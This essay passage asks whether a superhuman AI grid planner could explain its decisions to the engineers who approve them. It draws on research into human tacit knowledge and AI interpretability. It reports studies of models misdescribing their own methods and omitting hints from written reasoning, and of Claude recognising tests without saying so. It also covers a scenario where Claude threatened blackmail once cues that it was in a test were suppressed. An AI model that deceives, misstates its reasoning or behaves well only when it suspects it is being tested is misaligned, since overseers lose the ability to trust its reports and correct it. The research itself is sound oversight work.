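In an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931, two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Maier asked people to find several ways to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to one cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other. Most said the idea had just come to them, and fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord even when Maier pressed them. He had first shown some of them a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless. Everyone in this group credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

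Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed this result along with many others, including their own. They asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned the pairs' positions, and nearly all denied that position had mattered.

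In another study, Nisbett and a colleague had people read a long job application and varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Readers rated the applicant and then said how each fact had influenced them. Their reports correlated 0.94 with the facts' real effects on ratings of her intelligence, but −0.31 with the effects on how much they liked her. Other people, who guessed how such facts would affect them without seeing the application, gave almost the same answers as the readers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by applying common theories about what ought to influence them, and are right when the theory happens to be right.

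Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of their statistical tests were unsuitable. A reanalysis of the job application study found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own thinking. Each reader had also seen only one version of the application, so asking her about the effect of the coffee meant asking about a version she had never read. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also conceded that people might report more accurately if someone interrupted them in the middle of a judgement or coached them first.

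Even at face value, though, these experiments support premise 1 and weaken premise 3. The shoppers couldn't say that position had influenced them, but the psychologists could, because they had compared how often people chose the item in each position on the table, which required no introspection. But the psychologists could only describe shoppers in general. They couldn't tell whether position had swayed any particular shopper, and they could only guess why position mattered.

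### Running a sugar factory

Nisbett and Wilson studied single judgements. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied a skill that people acquired in the laboratory. People learned to control simple computer simulations and then answered written questions about them. The best known is a sugar factory, where the player chooses the number of workers each turn and tries to keep output at 9,000 tons. If W is the workforce in hundreds and P the output in thousands of tons, then

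P(this turn) = 2 × W − P(last turn)

The workforce, in hundreds, and the output, in thousands of tons, both run from 1 to 12. On about two-thirds of turns, the program randomly moves the output one step up or down. A player who made 5,000 tons last turn and hires 700 workers will get 2 × 7 − 5 = 9, or 9,000 tons, before any random step.

Practice made people better at controlling the simulations but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved control only when they also had to talk aloud as they worked. Across ten experimental conditions, people who controlled the system well tended to answer slightly worse, with an average correlation of −0.31. Psychologists cited this as evidence for two separate ways of learning, only one of which people can report.

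*Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) offers a simpler explanation. Good players reach the target and stay near it, so they see fewer combinations of workforce and output than bad players do. The questionnaire asks about combinations from the whole range, including many that good players have never seen. Among 38 students, those who had seen more combinations tended to hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answer more questions correctly (0.37). This can't be the whole explanation, because in a second experiment a group whose target kept changing saw more combinations but answered fewer questions correctly.

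The students may also not have had much skill to report. Buchner and colleagues simulated a player who hires 900 workers every turn, regardless of output. This player hit the target about 10 times in 30 turns on average, while the students hit it about 9 times in their second block of 30. Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, reviewed studies of the sugar factory and found little evidence for the strong split between skill and reportable knowledge. The experiment is therefore weaker support for premise 1 than its fame suggests.

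The experiment is an obviously flawed test of premise 3, because the experimenters could state the rule from having written the simulated factory. But like the bicycle formula, the rule lets an overseer check a decision without having the skill. Adding 9 to last turn's output in thousands of tons and halving the result gives the right workforce in hundreds. After an output of 5,000 tons, 700 workers is therefore the right choice, however the player arrived at it.

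### One minute of instruction

Hatcheries that supply egg farms want to sort chicks by sex within hours of hatching, so that they don't spend money feeding males, which will never lay. Professional chick sexers look inside a chick's vent for about half a second, sort around a thousand chicks an hour and get more than 98% right. Yet they say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide, according to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002). One sexer remembered a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel" (*Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, Last Word on Nothing).

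Irving Biederman, a psychologist who studies how people recognise objects, had tried on and off for almost twenty years to see the difference between male and female chicks in a published set of 18 pictures. For the paper *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987), he and a colleague watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that a bump the size of a pinhead was rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. Carlson agreed that this was the difference. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so the knowledge was never as wordless as its reputation suggests, but none of those interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram of the difference in their training.

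The researchers put the rule on a single sheet with four small drawings and tested people who had no experience with chicks. The sheet took about a minute to read.

| Group | First attempt at the 18 pictures | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet in between | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59% | 54% |
| Five professionals | 72% | (one attempt only) |

The novices didn't become better chick sexers than the professionals. The pictures came from an article about rare and difficult types, and the professionals had never worked from pictures. With live birds, professionals can squeeze the bump and watch it change shape. The researchers estimate that if the pictures had shown common types as often as they occur in a hatchery, the professionals would have scored 84% and the taught novices 90%.

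Even 90% accuracy would be too low for a hatchery. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each chick sorted correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so sexers had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything. At 90%, a novice would have lost more than $2.50 per hundred chicks. Sexers said they reached 95% in a few months but needed two to six years to reach their best, largely because they had to learn so many rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that an album of labelled pictures could greatly shorten this training, though they didn't test it. The part of the skill that fits on one sheet is therefore enough to question a sexer's decision but not to replace her, and the rest looks very laborious, but far from impossible, to put into words.

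It is less certain that the rule describes what the professionals do. They said they looked at the bump, but also that they matched each chick to one of many remembered types. After reading the sheet, novices tended to misjudge the same pictures as the professionals (a correlation of 0.82, up from 0.21). This could mean that both now relied on the same feature, or that some pictures were hard for anyone with a rough idea of what to look for. A more informative picture shows a female whose bump looks rounded only because of the camera angle. All five professionals called her a male, so the shape of the bump does sway experts, at least when they can't touch the chick.

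### Formulas that imitate a judge

Carlson had to point at the pictures before anyone could find his rule. Sometimes researchers can work from an expert's decisions alone. Suppose a clinical psychologist rates how severely ill several hundred patients are from their scores on a personality test. A researcher can fit a formula to the ratings:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are a patient's test scores, and a computer chooses the weights, the b's, to bring the predictions as close as possible to the psychologist's ratings. If two scales are scored in the same units and their weights are 0.6 and 0.1, the psychologist's ratings depend much more on the first scale, whatever she says about the second.

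Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies that compared such weights with the ones clinicians and stockbrokers said they used. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies, but almost all also found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the agreement came from training, because a broker can recite what he was taught about earnings and growth without observing his own thinking. They proposed asking brokers what weights a colleague uses. If those answers predict the colleague's decisions as well as the colleague's own account does, the colleague has no special insight into his own judgement. This sensible control would work just as well for checking a machine's account of itself.

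In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported that formulas fitted to clinicians' judgements generally diagnosed patients better than the clinicians themselves. This is surprising because the formulas were fitted without the correct diagnoses. The usual explanation is that a formula is more consistent. A clinician who is tired, or who has just seen a striking case, may rate two patients with identical scores differently, while the formula rates them the same. The formula also leaves out any skilled exceptions the clinician makes, so when it is more accurate, those exceptions must have improved the clinician's accuracy less than inconsistency reduced it.

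This is a more serious problem for premise 3 than chick sexing is, because an outsider's one-line statement of the expert's policy beat the expert. But the statement is hardly a faithful explanation. The clinician might have compared each patient with others she remembered, or asked whether one score passed a threshold. A weighted sum can imitate many such processes fairly well, as long as higher scores generally push the judgement in the same direction. It can use only cues that someone has quantified, so it would miss a nurse's "look of the baby" unless someone found a way to measure it.

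Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, used the word "superarticulacy" for programs that produce rules their human sources couldn't state. An expert describes a set of past cases by their attributes and gives the right decision for each. The program picks the attribute that best separates one decision from another, divides the cases by it and repeats this within each group until every case in a group has the same decision. Anyone can then read the result as a series of questions. For substations, the first might be whether the neighbouring lines can carry the load on the coldest evening. If they can, the next might be how old the transformers are.

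The expert still contributes more than the decisions, because someone has to choose which attributes to record. If no one recorded whether neighbouring lines could carry the load, the program would have to rely on related attributes and might produce a rule that fitted the old cases but failed on new ones. The rule may also be long and, like the rules of the medical program MYCIN, leave an engineer unsure why a particular series of answers leads to its conclusion.

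### A language model explains maths tutors

A language model can choose its own attributes and write its rules in plain English. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, using tutors who teach maths to young children online. Each conversation they used ends with a pupil's mistake, such as saying that Mike has ten cookies left after eating three of his four. An ordinary tutor had answered each mistake, and an expert had later written their own reply. The researchers gave 320 of these examples to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It listed eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt.

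The rival explanation came from earlier researchers who had interviewed four expert tutors. It has three steps: identify the type of error the pupil made, choose a strategy, and decide on the intention behind that strategy. The last two steps have long lists of options.

Cho and colleagues then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths, gave them one of several guides or none, and had each reply to five mistakes. The final sample was 456 people. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. Novices with no guide scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. With the interview guide, they scored 0.43 below. With the guide drawn from the experts' replies, the gap disappeared, with novices scoring 0.09 above the experts. The half-point difference between the two guides is unlikely to be due to chance.

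However, the advantage came mainly from caring, where the guide drawn from conversations reduced the gap by 0.82 points more than the interview guide did. The two guides did not differ reliably in usefulness. The second of the conversation guide's eight steps tells tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the novices' replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". This is good advice, but it is hard to believe that expert tutors could not put it into words, since the interview guide already listed "Encourage the student" as one of several options.

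The guide's layout may explain much of the result. When the researchers gave the model the same conversations but required exactly three steps, the resulting guide helped novices no more than the interview guide had. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, and general advice for tutors from two university websites scored about as well overall as the guide drawn from conversations. That guide did score 0.4 and 0.6 points higher on usefulness, which is the best evidence that the model had learned something specific to teaching maths.

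The scoring is the weakest part of the study. Eight experienced tutors also rated some of the replies, and their ratings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a rank correlation of 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether any child learned. If people recruited online can match expert tutors after reading eight tips, the scores probably don't capture most of what makes the experts good. The study therefore shows that a model can turn experts' behaviour into advice that people can use, but it gives little reason to think the advice contains the experts' tacit knowledge.

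Cho and colleagues see their results as support for Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. If their title is right, the results also count against premise 3, because a model put into words what the experts could not. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, failed at the same task, and its guides produced worse replies than the interview guide. Whether an expert's knowledge can be articulated may therefore depend on which person or model tries, and the number of candidates is growing.

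### What a single plan offers

Chick sexing and the clinicians' formulas were favourable cases because there were many decisions to learn from, only a few cues mattered, and someone could check whether an answer was right. The tutoring study also had many decisions, but it had only a score instead of right answers, so its result is hard to interpret.

A ten-year grid plan is a single case, and closing the substation is one decision in it, but the engineers can produce more cases by running the planner again. They could raise the forecast of winter demand by 5%, or delete a proposed power line, and see whether the new plan still includes the closure. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of shoppers because a shopper who has already chosen a pair of stockings can't choose again as if for the first time. An AI is easier to study from outside than any human expert in this respect, because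 engineers can restore it to the same starting state before each run.

The number of cues is a harder problem. If the plan depends on 1,000 inputs, the engineers can vary them one at a time in 1,000 runs. If combinations of inputs matter, there are 499,500 pairs to try and over 166 million groups of three. The engineers could start with the inputs that seem most relevant, but the closure surprised them because nothing they considered relevant explained it. As a shortcut, the planner could mark the part of the data it relied on most, as Carlson did with his circles, and the engineers could test that claim by changing only that part. But they might still see only numbers they can't interpret, whereas Biederman recognised a rounded bump as soon as he knew where to look.

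Right answers are scarcest of all, because no one can check now how a plan will turn out in 2036. When chick sexers disagreed about a chick, they cut it open and looked. Without such a check, a rule fitted to the planner's decisions describes what the planner does, including its mistakes. If training had taught the planner to favour plans that look good to engineers, an accurate rule would reproduce that bias, and might be the first sign of it.

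The engineers need different things from a rule depending on what worries them. Suppose they find that the planner closes a substation whenever the neighbouring lines could carry its load on the coldest evening on record. They can do that calculation themselves, and if the lines would hold, they have a justification for the closure, whether or not the planner actually used the rule. If they suspect that the planner has some other motive, such as winning approval, they need to know whether the rule still predicts its decisions in test cases where that motive would lead to a different choice. In one such case, the lines would hold but closing the substation would make the plan look worse to its approvers.

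Premise 3 is false as a general claim, because Biederman and Shiffrar's sheet of paper stated part of a skill that many chick sexers couldn't explain. The argument against explanation-based approval could survive with a narrower premise, that some of what a superhuman planner knows can't be put into checkable steps by anyone. But its defenders would have to show this from the content of the knowledge, such as how many inputs interact or whether people have concepts for them. They couldn't infer it from the planner's failure to explain itself, just as the chick sexers' failure to explain their skill didn't show that nobody could describe it.

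## Whether AI models can report how they reach their answers

Premise 2 is that when training gives a model superhuman skill, the model cannot state that skill as reasons. Researchers have mostly checked models' accounts of how they reach answers on tasks that people can also do, so the premise is largely untested. But if training produces this inability, it should already show up on easier tasks, and researchers can look for it by comparing a model's account of an answer with what happened inside the model.

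### Rules that nobody wrote into the network

Some philosophers apply the term "tacit knowledge" to AI models in a narrower sense, which comes from a 1990 paper by the philosopher Martin Davies. In this sense, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if something inside it works as the rule describes and causes its behaviour, but it doesn't store the rule as a statement. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. An expert system has explicit knowledge, because it looks up its rules in a database. A network merely conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule's, whatever produces them. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils. Testing it on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils would show which rule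 predicts its answers better, but not what inside the network produces them.

Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge in his sense:

1. The system's inputs and outputs mean something.
2. Inputs that follow a common pattern, such as all the sentences that place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, go through a common internal mechanism.
3. Those inputs share some physical property that sends them to that mechanism.

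He thought that neural networks failed the third condition because a network represents "coffee" by slightly different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that language models represent similar meanings by similar patterns, and that this similarity is enough for the model to process them in the same way.

Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited facts inside an early language model, for instance to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts alone, as Davies's second condition predicts, but there were exceptions. Other researchers found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the experiment is better evidence that the model has such a mechanism than of where it is.

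Polanyi called knowledge tacit when its holder could not put it into words, but Davies's definition has no such requirement. A model can have tacit knowledge, in Davies's sense, of where the Eiffel Tower is and still answer correctly whenever someone asks. To show that a model has such knowledge, researchers also have to state the rule themselves. Budding's conclusion therefore doesn't support premise 2, and it counts slightly against premise 3, that nobody can state what the possessor can't.

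Budding mentions a stronger kind of tacit knowledge, in which nobody could describe the internal mechanism in meaningful terms, even in principle. Such knowledge would support the argument against explanation-based approval, but Budding gives no example of it. Budding also points out that whether a description exists depends on the vocabulary available, since a structure with no everyday description may have a technical one.

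Lam (2022), in *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge*, starts from Noam Chomsky's related idea that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Lam proposes that an explanation of an AI system expresses a rule, and that people can justifiably say the system tacitly knows the rule if they find it inside the system. On this view, a rule that the engineers fitted to the grid planner's decisions would have only statistical support. To show that the planner used the rule, they would have to find the mechanism that produced the decisions, and ideally change it and check whether the planner still kept the substation open.

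Even then, they would have found a cause rather than a reason. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that a reason must show what made a decision seem good to the decision-maker, and that black-box models lack the recognisable concerns and beliefs this requires. Engineers who knew the planner's rule could still judge for themselves whether it justified the closure, so the lack of a reason matters less to an approver than it might seem.

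### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

The clearest case of a model misdescribing its own method involves addition. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They broke the model's activity into units that respond to recognisable things, such as a number ending in 9, and traced how these units affected one another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two paths that run in parallel.

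One path estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a total near 92. The other path deals only with the last digits, and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be off by almost five in either direction and the answer will still be right.

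When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers found no sign that it had used this method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. If so, its account resembles those of the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, who explained their judgements with common theories about what ought to influence such judgements.

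The unit for "6 plus 9" was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this unit with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The mechanism is a good candidate for tacit knowledge in Davies's sense because it serves many sums, as his second condition requires. It is also close to tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, because the model failed to state it when asked.

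But the researchers could state it, and others have done the same for different models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes how three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add two numbers by combining their helices, much as one might add hours by turning a clock hand. The paper tests this by changing the models' internal activity. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that another model, Llama 3.1 8B, has a general-purpose addition module that works on circular representations of numbers. Llama appears to use it to work out which month comes six months after August. A person can follow both explanations, though no human teacher would explain addition either way.

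An overseer who only wanted to approve the answer 95 could safely have accepted the model's account, because carrying the 1 is a sound justification that anyone can check. Accepting an equally conventional account of the substation closure would be riskier, because the engineers can't check the result as they can check a sum.

### Models that describe themselves correctly

Models can sometimes describe their own tendencies accurately even when nobody has told them what those tendencies are. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to show tendencies such as preferring risky options, using examples that never named the tendency. The models later described themselves as inclined to take risks. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between options such as homes and loans, giving each attribute a randomly chosen weight. The models could report these weights reasonably well,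 and further training made their reports more accurate, including for decisions the researchers had not taught them to make.

The second result is particularly useful because the weights were random, so the models can't have been repeating common theories about what buyers want. Someone could guess that a buyer cares about price, but not that he has an arbitrary preference for natural light over quiet. However, these choices depended on a few attributes with definite weights, and the researchers knew the right answers because they had set the weights.

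Models might also learn to make correct statements about themselves without detecting what is happening inside them at the time. Lindsey (2025) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from made-up answers. He therefore added the pattern of activity for a chosen concept to a model's internals and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Models could sometimes name the concept. This is better evidence than an ordinary conversation because the text the model reads gives no clue to the answer.

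Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to find out which parts of a model's activity it can report. At each stage of processing, the activity is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how a small change in h affects the model's final state, either immediately or later in the text, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

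J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂h

The researchers then applied J to h and scored every word in the model's vocabulary, using the model's own method of turning its final state into words. The top words are ones that the activity inclines the model to say at some point, even if it isn't about to say them. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" scored highly just before the model answered "soccer". When they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby".

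They also split the patterns for whole concepts into a part they could build from these word patterns and a remainder. The first part accounted for 6% to 7% of a typical concept's variance. Swapping this part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. So a small part of the model's activity controls most of what it can report, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) puts this whole part at less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities between this part and the small part of human brain activity that people can report.

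One of the experiments counts against premise 2, although the results otherwise look like strong support for it. The researchers gave the model passages with lines of a fixed width. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared among the top words, and altering the patterns for numbers had no effect. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared and the model answered 46. Changing the patterns for numbers in the forties into those for the sixties now changed its answer to 65. The model had used the line length without being able to report it, and asking about the length was enough to make it reportable.

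However, the model reported a length but not how it had measured it. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku could report that the answer was 95 but not the two paths that led to it. Much of the evidence for accurate self-report concerns what models represent or tend to prefer, which falls short of a faithful step-by-step explanation.

It is hard to predict how much of its work on a grid plan a model could report. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed most of the reportable activity, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, but its score on questions that took two steps of reasoning fell to almost zero. If planning a grid is like answering those questions, much of the work should involve concepts the planner can report. But the Dreyfus brothers would expect a planner with enough practice to stop reasoning in steps, and closing a substation might then become as automatic as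 breaking a line of text. The method also finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so some of the activity it misses may be reportable too.

### Putting activity into words

Other researchers don't ask the model about itself and instead train a second model to describe its activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first, the verbalizer V, receives the activity h at one point in a text and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor R, reads only the description and tries to recover h. Training rewards the pair for making the error small:

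error = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

share recovered = 1 − error / average of |h − mean of h|²

A useless description would recover 0, and a perfect one would recover 1. The pairs that the researchers evaluated recovered between 0.6 and 0.8. Even at those levels, the missing 20% to 40% could include what matters most, because only 6% to 7% of a concept's variance produced most of the effect in Gurnee and colleagues' swaps.

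The descriptions don't have to be true, or even readable, for the reconstruction error to be low. The researchers first trained the copies on ordinary summaries and penalised them for drifting too far. They then checked for a private code by rewording the descriptions or translating them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with these versions, so most of the information seems to lie in the words' ordinary meanings.

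The descriptions have led researchers to discoveries they could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, well before any Russian appeared. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

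The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. In one test, the instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model answered 42. The researchers changed the description so that even numbers earned a penalty, turned the edited text back into activity and added the difference to the model. It then gave odd numbers much more often. In another test, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

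The descriptions also contain many false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring points in the text were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they had no comparable way to check claims about what the model was planning, which are the ones an overseer would care about.

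The verbalizer starts as a copy of the original model, but it is trained separately and is given the original's activity at only one moment. This matters for premise 3 because, if the description is right, it is an outside account by a closely related model, not the original's own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave such descriptions to AI agents investigating a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. These agents found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data responsible.

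### What written reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an overseer can read it without special tools. Sometimes this reasoning matches how the model reached its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the step it wrote down, taking the square root of 64. But when asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. When the prompt also suggested an answer, the model worked backwards from that answer and wrote steps that would lead to it.

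Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning leaves out influences on its answer by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that an expert favours option C. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Tests in 2025 found that reasoning models often left it out. *Lie to Me* (2026) extends the test to 12 models. It counts only explicit mentions of the hint as faithful reasoning, so it may overstate how much models omit. It also notes that models may behave differently on open-ended tasks, such as writing code. A ten-year plan is even more open-ended, and an influence on it would rarely be as easy to isolate as a hint.

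Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the verbalizer to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested, on 16 evaluations. On 10 of them, the verbalizer's descriptions showed such signs in more than 5% of transcripts. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned in writing that it might be in a test. The same signs appeared in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The method can also miss signs. On one evaluation, it found fewer than appeared in the model's own writing, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 points in each long response.

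A suspicion that a model doesn't mention may still affect what it does. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut it down. The model never resorted to blackmail, and words like "fake" and "fictional" scored highly as it read the emails. When the researchers suppressed the patterns associated with those words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The suppression may also have disturbed the model in other ways, but the result suggests that an overseer could approve a system for behaving well in a trial without learning from its explanations that the good behavior depended on being in a trial.

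These cases are a reason to doubt the explanations models currently give, but only weak evidence for premise 2. The models left out a hint or a suspicion that would take one sentence to state, and the omission doesn't show that they were unable to report it.

### From known facts to a strategic judgement

Researchers can remove a concept from a model and see whether its answer changes, whereas they couldn't remove "look of the baby" from a nurse's brain to see whether she still called the doctor. They can also train a model to report more accurately what influenced its answers, as Plunkett and colleagues did, provided they can find out what those influences were. The engineers could do this for the grid planner by rerunning it with different inputs to measure how each one affected its plans, then rewarding reports that matched their measurements.

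This access makes the skills of present models easier to articulate than comparable human skills, but using it can be slow. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand their method's results for a single prompt of a few dozen words, and the method captured only a fraction of the computation. By comparison, thirty years of hourly load readings from one substation contain about 263,000 numbers. The verbalizer's descriptions are much quicker to read, but someone still has to identify their false claims.

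In this research, a medical case comes closest to expert judgement. Anthropic's researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested disturbed vision. The researchers found units inside the model for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt hadn't mentioned. When they suppressed these units, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts. The model had reached an intermediate conclusion that a doctor could check, whereas tacit integration of the kind Polanyi described might have left none to find.

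But this was a textbook case. In a less clear case, about a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the researchers could not tell whether the model had weighed one diagnosis against another. In most of the successful cases, they also knew roughly what a correct account would look like, because they knew how to do the addition, had planted the concept themselves, or had read the same medical textbooks. The engineers have no such knowledge to help them check an account of why the substation should close.

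Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, objects to expecting more of machines than of people. Human scientists who classify data can't guarantee that they used only the relevant features either, since their minds are opaque to them, yet it can be rational to trust them. This is a fair point about classification, where colleagues can often check a scientist's answers against independent ones, but it is less reassuring about a ten-year plan, which can't be checked that way.

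The methods for reading a model's activity might also fail if the planner relied on a concept that people don't have. Gurnee and colleagues' method would show the nearest ordinary words, and a verbalizer might fluently describe something more familiar. An engineer could read either output and wrongly believe they had understood the concept. Researchers who extracted unfamiliar concepts from chess systems had a better test, because they could check whether strong players found better moves after studying a concept.

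## What people have learned from superhuman game play

Board games are a good source of evidence on premise 2, that superhuman competence produced by training is even harder to put into words than human competence. The best programs clearly play better than people, and players who study a program can measure whether they improve.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed the game's 37th stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. According to the web page *Move 37*, players traditionally claimed territory from the third and fourth lines, and thought a stone on the fifth gave away too much territory between it and the edge. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo a few months earlier, found the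 move odd at first and then beautiful, and said he had never seen a human play it. AlphaGo won the game.

Explanations appeared the same day. Kierulf (2016) pointed out in *AlphaGo Don't Care* that the move worked together with two of AlphaGo's earlier stones, one of which had broken another convention, and that AlphaGo gained ten points of territory there. Any Go player can follow this explanation, but it describes what happened in one game, and Lee could have replied differently. It also credits the move with gaining territory, which a human player would have wanted. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin.

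Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, thought this difference explained why professionals misjudged the games. They judged positions to be even when Lee may have been falling steadily behind, and sometimes couldn't see why a move was strong even after AlphaGo had played it. He compared them to someone in the 11th century looking at a diagram of an air conditioner. He thought the most people could say about such a move was that it would lead to a win, which doesn't explain why it would.

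Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game after playing some strange moves, and Yudkowsky added a warning to his essay. AlphaGo now seemed to play many moves that looked stupid because people couldn't understand them, and a few that really were stupid. Anyone who had learned from Move 37 to trust AlphaGo's odd moves would have trusted the bad ones too.

Later that year, Fan and two top professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, published commentaries on the whole match. They could draw on AlphaGo's own running assessments, according to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016). In a companion commentary, *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan asked Gu and Zhou about an unusual exchange near the start of a game AlphaGo had played against itself, and they told him that it didn't lose anything. Their answer gives a reason not to object to the exchange,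 but it doesn't explain why AlphaGo chose it.

The evidence that Move 37 was good is stronger than the evidence for why it was good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later program, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. A full explanation would also let players judge when a stone on the fifth line works in positions they haven't seen. The account based on ten points of territory doesn't do this, so it mostly describes the move in familiar terms. An overseer scoring the move in advance might well have given it a low score, which is a problem for any training that rewards approval.

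Professionals changed how they played anyway. In comments that DeepMind (2017) published, Zhou said that AlphaGo made players feel freer, that "no move is impossible to play anymore," and that everyone was now trying styles nobody had tried before. This shows that players were willing to experiment, but not that they understood the moves they borrowed or won more games with them. They could at least find out whether a borrowed move worked by playing it, because they would soon start losing games if it didn't.

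### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people don't have, then tried to teach them to people.

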